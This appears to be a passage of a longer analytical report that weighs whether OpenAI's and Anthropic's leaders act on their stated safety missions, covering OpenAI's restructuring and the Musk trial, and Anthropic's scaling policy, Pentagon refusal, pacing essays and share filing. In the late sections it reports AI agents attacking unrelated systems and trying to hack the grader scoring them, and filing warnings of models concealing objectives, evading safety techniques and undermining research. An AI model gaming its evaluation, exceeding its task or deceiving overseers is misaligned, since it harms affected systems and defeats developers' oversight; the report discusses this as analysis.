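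OpenAI's leaders also gave much the same reason for the structure in private. In October 2022, someone at OpenAI drafted a reply to Musk saying that they "saw no alternative to a structure change" given the capital they needed, and that the board could cancel all equity if safety required it. Because the reply was meant for Musk, a hostile former colleague, it is weak evidence of what they said among themselves.

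OpenAI hoped to work out how to make a return "only once we've created safe AGI", but this part of the plan failed almost at once. Karpathy's warning about investors proved more accurate. By 2020, OpenAI had to show that its technology could bring in revenue before anyone would invest more, so it built its first product.

### December 2024, sentence by sentence

In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) proposed turning the for-profit into a public benefit corporation that would run the business, while the nonprofit held shares in it and did charitable work. The text is short and its argument depends on a handful of sentences:

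| OpenAI's claim | How well it holds up |
|---|---|
| In the early days "we thought that progress relied on key ideas" | True. Sutskever wrote as much in February 2016. |
| It later needed more capital than it "could obtain with donations" | Probably true of $10 billion, though in 2017 the founders had hopes of raising hundreds of millions. |
| To raise more by 2020, it "needed to demonstrate that our technology could generate revenue" | Plausible, but this means that investors had already changed the plan of 2019. |
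| Its pursuit of leadership "can inspire other organizations to advance the mission too" | Possible. But it counts new competitors as a benefit, whereas the Charter feared a race. |
| Rivals' spending of hundreds of billions shows "what it will really take" to pursue the mission | It shows what it takes to keep up with rivals. |
| Investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" | Possibly true, but OpenAI names no investor who had refused to invest. |
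| The board cannot "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission" | True, and in 2019 OpenAI had presented this as a protection. |
| The nonprofit cannot "easily do more than control the for-profit" | This treats control as a limitation. Under the plan the nonprofit would have more money and lose control. |
| The mission is "a continuous objective" rather than the building of one system | A mission without an end also creates a need for capital without an end. In 2019 OpenAI still wrote of a time when its mission would be complete. |

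In the most important sentence, the one about rivals' spending, OpenAI infers what its mission requires from what other companies invest. That inference holds only if the mission requires matching them. In 2017 Sutskever tried to estimate what AGI would cost to build. By 2024 OpenAI was using its competitors' budgets as the estimate, and those competitors could use OpenAI's budget the same way.

In the post, OpenAI also treats two separate changes as one. Issuing ordinary shares without a cap would clearly make it easier to raise money, but OpenAI never says that investors had demanded an end to the nonprofit's control.

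### What OpenAI gave up in 2025

OpenAI dropped the second change within five months, announcing in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. Axios' *OpenAI scuttles for-profit transformation* (2025) notes that Altman had wanted to make the company independent of the nonprofit. In a letter to employees, published by OpenAI (2025), Altman said the decision followed talks with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states.

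Altman kept the other change, the removal of the cap on profits. He explained that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not with many strong companies. But if competition will keep profits below the cap, the cap costs investors nothing and there is little reason to remove it. It matters to them only if they think OpenAI might make more than the cap allows, which is the situation the cap was designed for. Altman's better reason was simplicity, since ordinary stock is easier to sell.

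By September the plan included a stake for the nonprofit worth more than $100 billion, which *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) again linked to raising "the capital required to accomplish our mission". When OpenAI completed the change in October, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth about $130 billion, and it will receive more if the company reaches a certain valuation. The foundation promised to spend $25 billion, at first on health and on protecting society from AI's risks.

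Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit would have received nearly everything if OpenAI became vastly profitable. It now has a stake worth about a quarter of the company. This leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI does fairly well, but much worse off if AGI creates the enormous wealth OpenAI's founders predicted.

The retreat is a useful test of the necessity argument. OpenAI had presented an independent company as part of what the mission required, but it went ahead without one when it had to satisfy two public officials. Its leaders may have thought in December that independence was necessary and then learned otherwise, but they did not say so, and outside pressure changed the plan.

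Investors may also have accepted the nonprofit's control because they expected it to interfere little. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, report that the Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, Microsoft owns 27%, and other investors and employees own 47%. The two law scholars consider OpenAI "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder", whatever its formal structure. They point to November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman and he returned within days.

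### The trial

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. "It's not OK to steal a charity," he told the jury.

Brockman's notes were the most damaging exhibit. He testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, about thirty times the sum he had once hoped for. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, then asked why he had not given most of it to the Foundation. According to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*, a reposted news report, Brockman testified that his financial interests still came second to the mission. His stake gives him a great deal to lose if he concludes that OpenAI should have remained a nonprofit, but it doesn't show whether he puts the mission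 first, because a founder who cared only about the mission might own the same shares.

Altman testified that he and his co-founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", which is consistent with the 2017 emails. He also said Musk had abandoned them and "jeopardized the mission". Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, told the court about concerns over Altman's truthfulness. Molo built his closing argument on these concerns, telling jurors that if they did not believe Altman, the defendants "cannot win", according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

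OpenAI argued that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk knew this. Its lawyers said his donations came without conditions and that the restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind. The emails support much of this defence, since Musk had proposed a for-profit himself and OpenAI sent him the 2019 announcement in advance. His only comment was a request that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it. However, OpenAI's founding certificate, quoted by PC Gamer, states that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". That clause covers the nonprofit, which still exists, and does not by itself determine how much its leaders may earn from a company it controls.

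On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued after the three-year limit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed the claims. The verdict form shows that the jury answered only questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether anyone had enriched himself unjustly, so OpenAI cannot cite the verdict as proof that it stayed true to its mission.

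Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Judge Gonzalez Rogers thought he would struggle, because the question of when he learned of the facts was a factual one and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer. OpenAI says on an undated page of its website that "the court has affirmed" the verdict, but it does not name the court and may mean only that Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict.

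Musk had much to gain from the case. In 2023 he launched a competitor, xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. He was asking the court to remove Altman and undo OpenAI's for-profit structure shortly before OpenAI hoped to sell shares to the public. He admitted in court that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its models, The Next Web reported. Two days before the trial he proposed a settlement, and when Brockman rebuffed him, he wrote that Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America" by the end of the week, according to The Ringer (2026). However, he wanted any damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, not to himself. His motives are a good reason to distrust his selection of quotations, but they don't change what Brockman wrote in 2017.

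### Mission, money and rivalry in the same documents

| What the documents show | Examples |
|---|---|
| Mission reasoning that came before a commercial decision | Sutskever's emails on computing power; his and Brockman's objection to giving Musk control of AGI |
| Personal or competitive motives | Brockman's question about $1 billion; the admission about financial returns; Musk's demand for a majority of the shares |
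| Either or both | The wish to beat Google; the appeal to the moral high ground; Altman's wish to keep his colleagues happy; the profit cap |

Before they had a for-profit to defend, OpenAI's leaders already believed that AGI would take billions of dollars. This suggests they were sincere about needing capital, but it is much weaker evidence that they were sincere about their reasons for the structure they chose. Musk accepted the same estimate and concluded that he should control the company or that Tesla should absorb it. Brockman and Sutskever concluded that they needed a for-profit in which they would own shares. Each reasoned from that estimate to the arrangement that suited him, but the estimate alone did not favour any of these arrangements over the others.

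Altman's motives are harder to judge than the others'. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* also quotes the September 2017 email in which Brockman and Sutskever, who had worked with him for nearly two years, asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They told him that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed. He replied the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", which did not answer the question.

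## Case history: Anthropic's decisions on release, funding and its promise to pause

Musk's lawsuit exposed OpenAI's founding emails, but no lawsuit has exposed Anthropic's. Anyone judging the sincerity of Anthropic's leaders therefore has to rely more on what they did, especially when the company's mission conflicted with its financial interests.

### The first Claude, 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, more than six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It could have launched a chatbot first, but it used the model for safety research and did not release it until March 2023. In *Core views on AI safety*, the company explained that it wanted to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, and that by then Claude's lead over publicly available models had shrunk. Amodei later said that Anthropic "didn't cause the big acceleration" that followed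 ChatGPT.

By delaying, Anthropic probably lost the chance to own the best-known chatbot in the world, and nobody can say what that would have been worth. But its leaders did not knowingly give up that much, because hardly anyone in mid-2022 expected chatbots to become so popular. The company had also raised $580 million that April, so it had little immediate need for revenue. Even so, a company that cared only about winning would have had no obvious reason to wait.

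The delay also didn't prevent the race, which began when another company released a chatbot. Anthropic's leaders could reasonably have concluded that holding back achieves little if other companies don't, and they used that argument to justify a much bigger decision in 2026.

### The fundraising pitch, 2023

By April 2023 Anthropic was seeking up to $5 billion to build a model ten times more capable than any then available. In an investor pitch leaked that month, it predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

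A promise to stay slightly behind would have raised less money, so the option Anthropic chose was also the more profitable one. A month earlier, Anthropic had published its mission-based reason, which was that safety research needs frontier models. That reason supports staying close to the frontier, but the pitch was about getting too far ahead for others to catch up. The pitch also created a risk for the mission, because rivals who believed its prediction had more reason to hurry.

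The pitch is compatible with restraint if Anthropic planned to build the best models and sell only the second-best. A company can deter newcomers by holding improvements in reserve, without releasing anything new. But it is hard to believe that people would invest billions in a company that had told them it would never sell its best product, even though investors do sometimes accept strange terms. OpenAI, for example, had told its own to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Start-ups exaggerate to investors, so the pitch is weak evidence of what Anthropic planned and better evidence that its leaders stressed different things to different audiences.

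### Claude 3 and the frontier, 2024

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that it outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks. Releasing it was also the profitable choice, and Anthropic again justified it by saying that safety research and influence require frontier models. The release hurt Anthropic's reputation because some of its supporters thought it had promised not to release a model better than its competitors' models.

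Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had believed that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen got a similar impression from a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022. As he understood it, Anthropic would train the strongest models it could for research but release only second-best ones and let someone else release better ones first. The first two generations of Claude fit that description.

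No one has produced a written promise. In *Core views*, Anthropic said that "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", but it was explaining why it left some research unpublished. Amodei said in a 2022 interview that "we shouldn't be racing ahead", and in a 2023 interview that Anthropic had done a lot "to stay on the frontier". An Anthropic safety researcher who had asked about the strategy before joining remembered a looser plan to think carefully about each release and advance capabilities for the sake of safety. Others pointed out that Claude 3 was only slightly better than the year-old GPT-4, and that OpenAI was surely building something stronger.

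Moskovitz and Branwen got much the same impression, so they were probably not solely responsible for the misunderstanding. Amodei may have changed his mind after ChatGPT, which would have been reasonable, but Anthropic never announced a change. The ambiguity helped the company, because people who feared a race could support it while investors heard that it intended to win one. But an accidental ambiguity would have helped just as much, so this doesn't show that anyone intended to mislead.

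### Gulf money, 2025

In a memo leaked in July 2025, Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He had argued the year before that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, and he expected accusations of hypocrisy. He disliked enriching dictators, but wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

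Amodei relied mainly on the necessity argument. The Gulf states had perhaps $100 billion or more to invest, and he argued that without it Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier. Anthropic would have raised the most by accepting whatever the investors wanted in return, such as data centres in the region. Amodei proposed instead to see how much it could raise without such conditions, probably "many billions", and to "hold firm if they ask".

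He also described how this could go wrong. Investors who might join the next round have some "soft power" even without formal rights, and he worried that the largest sums might come only with conditions. DeepMind's founders had discovered something similar about Google after selling their company to it.

The memo is fairly good evidence that Amodei believed the argument, because he admitted its downsides to employees who were likely to object. It is less clear whether Anthropic needed the money. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a $13 billion round that September, and the press had earlier reported a target of $5 billion to $10 billion. Other investors were evidently willing, so Anthropic may have been able to survive without Gulf money, though less comfortably.

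### The original promise to pause

Anthropic made its most specific promise about its own models in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The policy defined a series of AI safety levels, loosely based on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model would reach level 3, for example, if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone. For each level, Anthropic had to put security measures in place before training such a model and further safeguards before releasing it.

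Under the procedure, Anthropic would test a model whenever the effective computing power used to train it had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to trigger well before a model became dangerous, with a margin of about sixfold, so that a model could not go from safe to dangerous between two tests. If a model triggered a test and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training.

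In a footnote about avoiding a race to the bottom, Anthropic wrote that other companies' models posing a danger "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" do the same. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and said it would then consult governments and explain its decision publicly.

Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause". This would have limited the necessity argument more than any other clause, because a company that can afford to stop can't say it has to keep going for the money. By October 2026, Anthropic had committed to buying about $800 billion of computing power, which makes a long pause much harder to afford.

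Anthropic encouraged people to take the promise seriously. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government's safety agenda, the company said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the commitment to pause perhaps its most notable aspect. However, the board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so keeping the promise was up to the board.

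The policy did change how Anthropic behaved. In May 2025 the company turned on its level 3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, although it had no proof that the risk was high. The protections included filters that sometimes annoyed paying customers by blocking harmless requests.

### What version 3 changed

Until Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) in February 2026, the policy still publicly bound the company not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards in place.

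Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

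| | Version 1 (2023) | Version 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **When Anthropic must stop** | Whenever its safeguards fall behind its models | Only in certain situations, which depend on its rivals |
| **What rivals' conduct changes** | Nothing, short of an extreme emergency | Whether the duty to delay applies at all |
| **What counts as safe enough** | Listed measures for level 3, with higher levels to follow | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained |
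| **Plans for improving safety** | Requirements to meet before going further | A public roadmap of goals, which Anthropic may revise |
| **Reporting** | Test results, where possible | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, and that promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The other is when all relevant competitors have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. It makes no such promise when a less careful rival is close behind, which is the situation that worries it most.

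Anthropic deserves some credit for promising in writing to use a lead for safety, which people who defend racing often assume a leader would do. But leading labs now overtake each other within months, so Anthropic may never have the lead that the promise depends on.

In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone still lowers the risk. This gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's argument, but the argument depends on some labs being more careful than others, and the model leaves that out. If Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right that a credible commitment to caution slows rivals down, Anthropic gave up much of that influence when it made its own caution depend on what its rivals do.

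### The case that the new rules are better

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He helped invent such policies in 2023. He says he never expected them to produce a voluntary pause, but wanted them to make companies work harder on safeguards and to give legislators something to copy. The second aim was partly met, as GovAI, an AI governance research centre, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that such policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

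Karnofsky thinks a safety goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He considers the level 3 target for stopping people from tricking Claude into helping with weapons to be such a goal, and believes Anthropic would not have met it without the policy. The next levels seemed to require protecting models from the best-resourced governments, possibly within two years. He saw no way to do that except by pausing, perhaps for years. People either tried approaches that were unlikely to work or hoped the deadline would not arrive.

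He also argues that the old policy made it harder to be honest about risk. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, the policy would have required it to stop or slow down, which "could be extremely damaging to the company". He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models were not that capable, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he favors the new risk reports because people can describe a risk more frankly when admitting it does not shut down their company.

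He also doubts that a pause would warn anyone. Even after a large experiment, Anthropic could not show convincingly that its level 3 models were dangerous, only that they might be. A company that stopped on such evidence might seem to be raising a false alarm, and some of its rivals would see an opportunity.

These are good reasons to doubt the old design, but most of them were already available in 2023. Anthropic had strong competitors then, and it said their conduct was no excuse. Karnofsky says the revision was not a response to a sudden rise in risk or to recent news about regulation. He thinks the unilateral promise was a mistake from the beginning, and he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

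### The case that the rule went when it began to bind

Critics, however, argue that for more than two years the promise to pause barely restricted Anthropic, while it attracted staff and reassured people who worried about a race. Anthropic removed it when its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its public log of changes to the policy that confidently ruling out one threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult", and it released version 3 two weeks later. Crossing that threshold would have required a written safety case rather than a pause, but the next thresholds were more demanding.

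Karnofsky's account supports the critics on timing, since he says the old rule was distorting decisions because the next levels were approaching. Defenders can answer that this is when anyone would notice a badly designed rule. He had also been pushing for the change for about a year, so it was not a last-minute attempt to avoid the rule. The timing is consistent with a bad rule, but also with a good rule and a company unwilling to make the sacrifices it required.

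A sharper objection is that if staff were under pressure to find a model safe when the answer could stop the company, they may be under similar pressure to find an argument "strong". The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on each risk report. The board and the Trust must also approve it if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous. At first, Anthropic required an outside review only if a model was highly capable and the company had removed important information from the public report.

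Anthropic later strengthened some oversight measures and weakened others. In April 2026 it gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, adopted in July, Anthropic must disclose that it has removed information from a public report, but it now has to show the complete version to at least 200 employees rather than to all regular staff. Anthropic also says in the policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the policy does not cover. This is a statement of intent, and Anthropic could comply with it by considering a pause and deciding against one.

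### Written promises and remembered ones

Some critics say that Anthropic's leaders broke commitments or quietly weakened them, and conclude that the company is untrustworthy unless its governance changes. The evidence varies a lot from one commitment to another.

| Alleged promise | Evidence for it | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Not to advance the frontier | Memories of private conversations | Released Claude 3, then stronger models |
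| To plan its finances for a pause | The 2023 policy | Dropped the clause without listing the change in its changelog |
| To define each level's tests before training models at the level below | The 2023 policy | Dropped it by October 2024, critics say, and acknowledged this in March 2025 |
| To protect level 3 models from theft by sophisticated insiders | The policy before May 2025, with an exception for the most advanced state-backed insiders | Excluded all sophisticated insiders about a week before releasing its first level 3 model |
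| To pause if safeguards fell behind | The policy until February 2026 | Replaced it openly and gave reasons |
| Never to loosen the policy | Memories of talks with employees | Loosened it, as the text had always allowed |

Anthropic quietly deleted the financial clause, and this is the most damaging entry because the promise was in writing and the company gave no reason for dropping it. The change on insiders looks bad because of its timing, but Anthropic explained it. It argued that the main danger at level 3 was many people misusing an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one added little to that danger.

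Anthropic has also admitted small failures voluntarily. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic techniques out of others. It was less forthcoming about severance agreements that barred some departing employees from criticising the company or revealing that they were barred from doing so. In July 2024, after a critic had made the agreements public, Anthropic said it would stop enforcing these terms. A co-founder said that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them, but a former employee replied that his had been explicit. Anthropic now promises in the policy that no such agreement will stop staff from raising safety concerns.

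Employees who answered the critics accepted some of the facts but rejected the interpretation. One wrote that he had non-public information pointing the other way and kept a written list of red lines that would make him resign. His account may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it. Other readers objected that "untrustworthy" means little without a standard of comparison, and that leaders in a fast-moving field have to change their minds.

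The critics' best reply is that Anthropic's leaders usually change their minds in the direction that competition favours, whereas leaders who were honestly learning should sometimes adopt a costly new restriction. The Trust's new powers are a partial exception to this pattern. But honest leaders might also move steadily in one direction if competition kept getting fiercer.

### The refusal to the Pentagon, 2026

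In the same week that it published version 3, Anthropic refused the US defence department's demand to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had held a defence contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. It insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department threatened severe penalties if Anthropic did not give way by 27 February.

Accepting would have protected the contract and avoided the penalties, and other AI companies later agreed to similar terms. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He argued that mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values and that today's AI is not reliable enough to select and attack targets alone. He did not object to most military work and thought autonomous weapons might eventually prove important for defence.

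President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with every firm that works for the military. Anthropic sued, and its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. In March, a federal judge in California blocked much of the government's action, but an appeals court in Washington left a separate designation in force while the case continued.

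Anthropic also gained from refusing. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart that weekend, and giving in might have driven away researchers who are hard to replace. Anthropic's revenue also kept growing quickly, so the worst losses evidently did not happen. But the refusal is still the clearest costly signal in Anthropic's history, because the government had warned Amodei roughly what it would do and he could not have known that the company would avoid the worst losses.

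### What the pattern supports

| Decision | How the mission reason relates to the money |
|---|---|
| Holding back Claude, 2022 | It cost money, though nobody knew how much |
| The investor pitch, 2023 | It permitted what competition favoured |
| Releasing Claude 3, 2024 | It permitted what competition favoured |
| Turning on level 3 protections, 2025 | It cost some money and customer goodwill |
| Seeking Gulf investment, 2025 | Unclear: it justified taking the money, but also refusing conditions whose value nobody outside knows |
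| Replacing the promise to pause, 2026 | It permitted what competition favoured, though the old rule may also have been a bad one |
| Refusing the Pentagon, 2026 | It put billions of dollars at risk |

Leaders who used the mission only as rhetoric would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms, so Anthropic's refusal is evidence against the most cynical view of the company. But its costly choices were all about who could use a model, when, and for what. As far as outsiders can tell, none of them slowed the training of its next model. Each time Anthropic decided whether to stay at the frontier, its mission and competitive reasons favored the same choice, so these decisions can't show which of the two was responsible.

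## Public essays against a securities filing: Anthropic's call to slow down and its share offering

In September 2026 Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down. Six weeks later Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and eleven days after trading began it announced a delay in training its next model, apparently its first such delay. Its leaders addressed the public, legislators and investors within weeks of each other, so the reasons they gave each group can be compared.

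### Why a prospectus is different evidence

The State of AI, an AI news site, wrote that existential risk (the danger that AI could destroy humanity) had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss because its warnings set it apart from rivals. Investors can sue over misstatements or omissions in a prospectus, the main part of a share-offering filing, but Amodei took no such risk with his September essay.

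Liability also distorts a prospectus. A company is far more likely to get into trouble for omitting a risk than for listing one too many, so its lawyers list every risk they can think of. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic used about 94 of roughly 300 pages for threats to its business. Its warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is therefore weak evidence that its leaders expect a catastrophe. Their statements about their plans are more informative, because investors could sue them for describing plans they did not have.

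### The September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says two things changed his mind. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the "grader" scoring them.

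The incident did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He added that Anthropic had experienced similar, less severe incidents.

A leader's change of position looks more sincere when it follows events that outsiders can date and check. But the speed-up can't have been a complete surprise, because Anthropic had written in February that it found it hard to rule out one of its own thresholds for automated AI research.

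Amodei proposed "pacing", by which he means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training. His plan has three steps:

- Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders, such as the AI testing organisation METR, lasting access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
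- Democratic coordination. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support to be legal.
- Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them.

Embedded evaluators were the only measure Anthropic committed to on its own. They would make a slowdown easier to verify, but they do not slow development by themselves. Limits on speed depended on other companies and governments. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

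This was less of a break with Anthropic's earlier position than it may seem. In February, when the company replaced its promise to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026). In June, Anthropic wrote that a meaningful slowdown would take "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries", in a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations. By September, Amodei was much more certain that a slowdown was desirable, but he still thought it had to be collective.

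He also defended his refusal to support a pause when people first called for one in 2023, asking what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so in his view studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

This argument has some merit, but it makes it harder to claim that safety research needs ever stronger models. Amodei calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If so, researchers have plenty to study without a new one. He also says that society needs more time to deliberate about AI, which was just as true in 2023.

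### How rivals and critics responded

Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, all reacted favourably within hours, by Parekh's account. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, disagreed, and the response from Washington was that the proposal was a hoax. The other executives could agree without committing to anything, because the proposal did not yet bind anyone, and a company that trails Anthropic has an obvious reason to want it to slow down. Their support is therefore weak evidence of the proposal's merit, and so is Huang's objection, since he sells chips that a slowdown might leave unsold.

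On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and disclosed that the company had paused training its most capable models in September. OpenAI may have paused because of its own incident rather than Amodei's essay. Even so, the pause weakens the argument that a careful lab has to keep going because its rivals never stop. Parekh notes that Altman and Brockman specified no waiting period, enforcement or role for government.

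David Karpf, who often analyzes technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but disagrees about who should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and was preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

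### The November essay

On 30 November Amodei partly answered that objection by asking for legislation. In his second essay on pacing, he proposes five principles that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and he lists steps Anthropic is already taking. The right-hand column gives the nearest equivalent to each principle.

| What Amodei wants in law | What Anthropic is doing alone |
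|---|---|
| A risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally | Periodic public reports on overall risk |
| Testing by government or licensed third parties, with the power to block releases and training runs | No general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse |
| Embedded evaluators at every frontier company | Working with embedded evaluators |
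| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to improve the next one | A wait of 14 days |
| A block on models whose capabilities outrun their safety and security | A delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in the main training of its next model |

Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from its capability teams to safety and security work, and more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability leads, were making the same move. Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He says that no incident caused the training delay and that the delay could last longer.

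The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days roughly measures how much Anthropic will do without its rivals. If Amodei thinks safety requires at least 60 days, 14 is too short, and he evidently accepts some extra risk to keep up. But we would expect the same choice from someone who sincerely believes that a careful company must not fall far behind.

The training delay is more substantial. Amodei points out that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose much of any lead in six weeks. Investors did not seem alarmed, since the shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement. They may have thought the delay would do the business little harm, or expected new laws to help Anthropic, but one morning's trading isn't enough to tell which.

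### What Anthropic told investors

On the first page of its October filing, Anthropic calls its structure "novel" and says it chose to be a public benefit corporation because of its commitment to AI safety. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a reprinted Reuters report, says Anthropic told investors that the co-founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". On its share-offering website, Anthropic introduced the founders' letter with a passage about faster science, economic growth and cures for disease. The only hint of danger in that passage is the condition "if managed well".

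Mowshowitz examined the filing at length and took a harsher view of what Anthropic was telling investors. The company's own words support some of his conclusions better than others.

| Mowshowitz's reading | Anthropic's own words | How well they fit |
|---|---|---|
| It mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger | It warns of existential risk, and of models that conceal their objectives | Too harsh on the wording, though the warnings sit among many ordinary ones |
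| It will not pace the frontier alone | In September it committed alone only to embedded evaluators | Right in October, but partly out of date by 30 November |
| Its core plan is to have AI build better AI, and it expects to lose to rivals otherwise | Its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" | The quotation shows that the process has begun, but not that the business depends on it |
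| The founders will largely run the company | They hold 50.1% of the general vote | Mostly right, but they do not choose most of the directors |
| The founders and employees together can overrule the trust | Employees' special stock votes "only on certain limited matters" | Possible, but the phrase does not establish it |

The essays and the filing differ most on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors. In September Amodei wrote that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Six weeks later, if Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. The two statements are compatible if Amodei wants a rule for everyone and intends to compete until there is one. But Amodei's essays say that Anthropic stays at the frontier to make AI safer, while the company tells investors that it must automate its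 research to survive as a business.

The filing also contains some unusually frank warnings. Anthropic says that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, so its ability to measure whether they are aligned, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intend, "may decline". It also says that misaligned models used inside the company could undermine its research or introduce weaknesses into the next generation of models. A lawyer might have insisted on these warnings, but they closely match the fears in Amodei's essay, so he was warning the public and investors about much the same dangers.

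Anthropic also had to tell investors about its dispute with the Pentagon, warning that the fight could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled and that customers might delay purchases. A district court had largely sided with Anthropic in August, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the government's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. The refusal still threatened Anthropic's business eight months later, which makes it a stronger costly signal than the early rise in downloads suggested.

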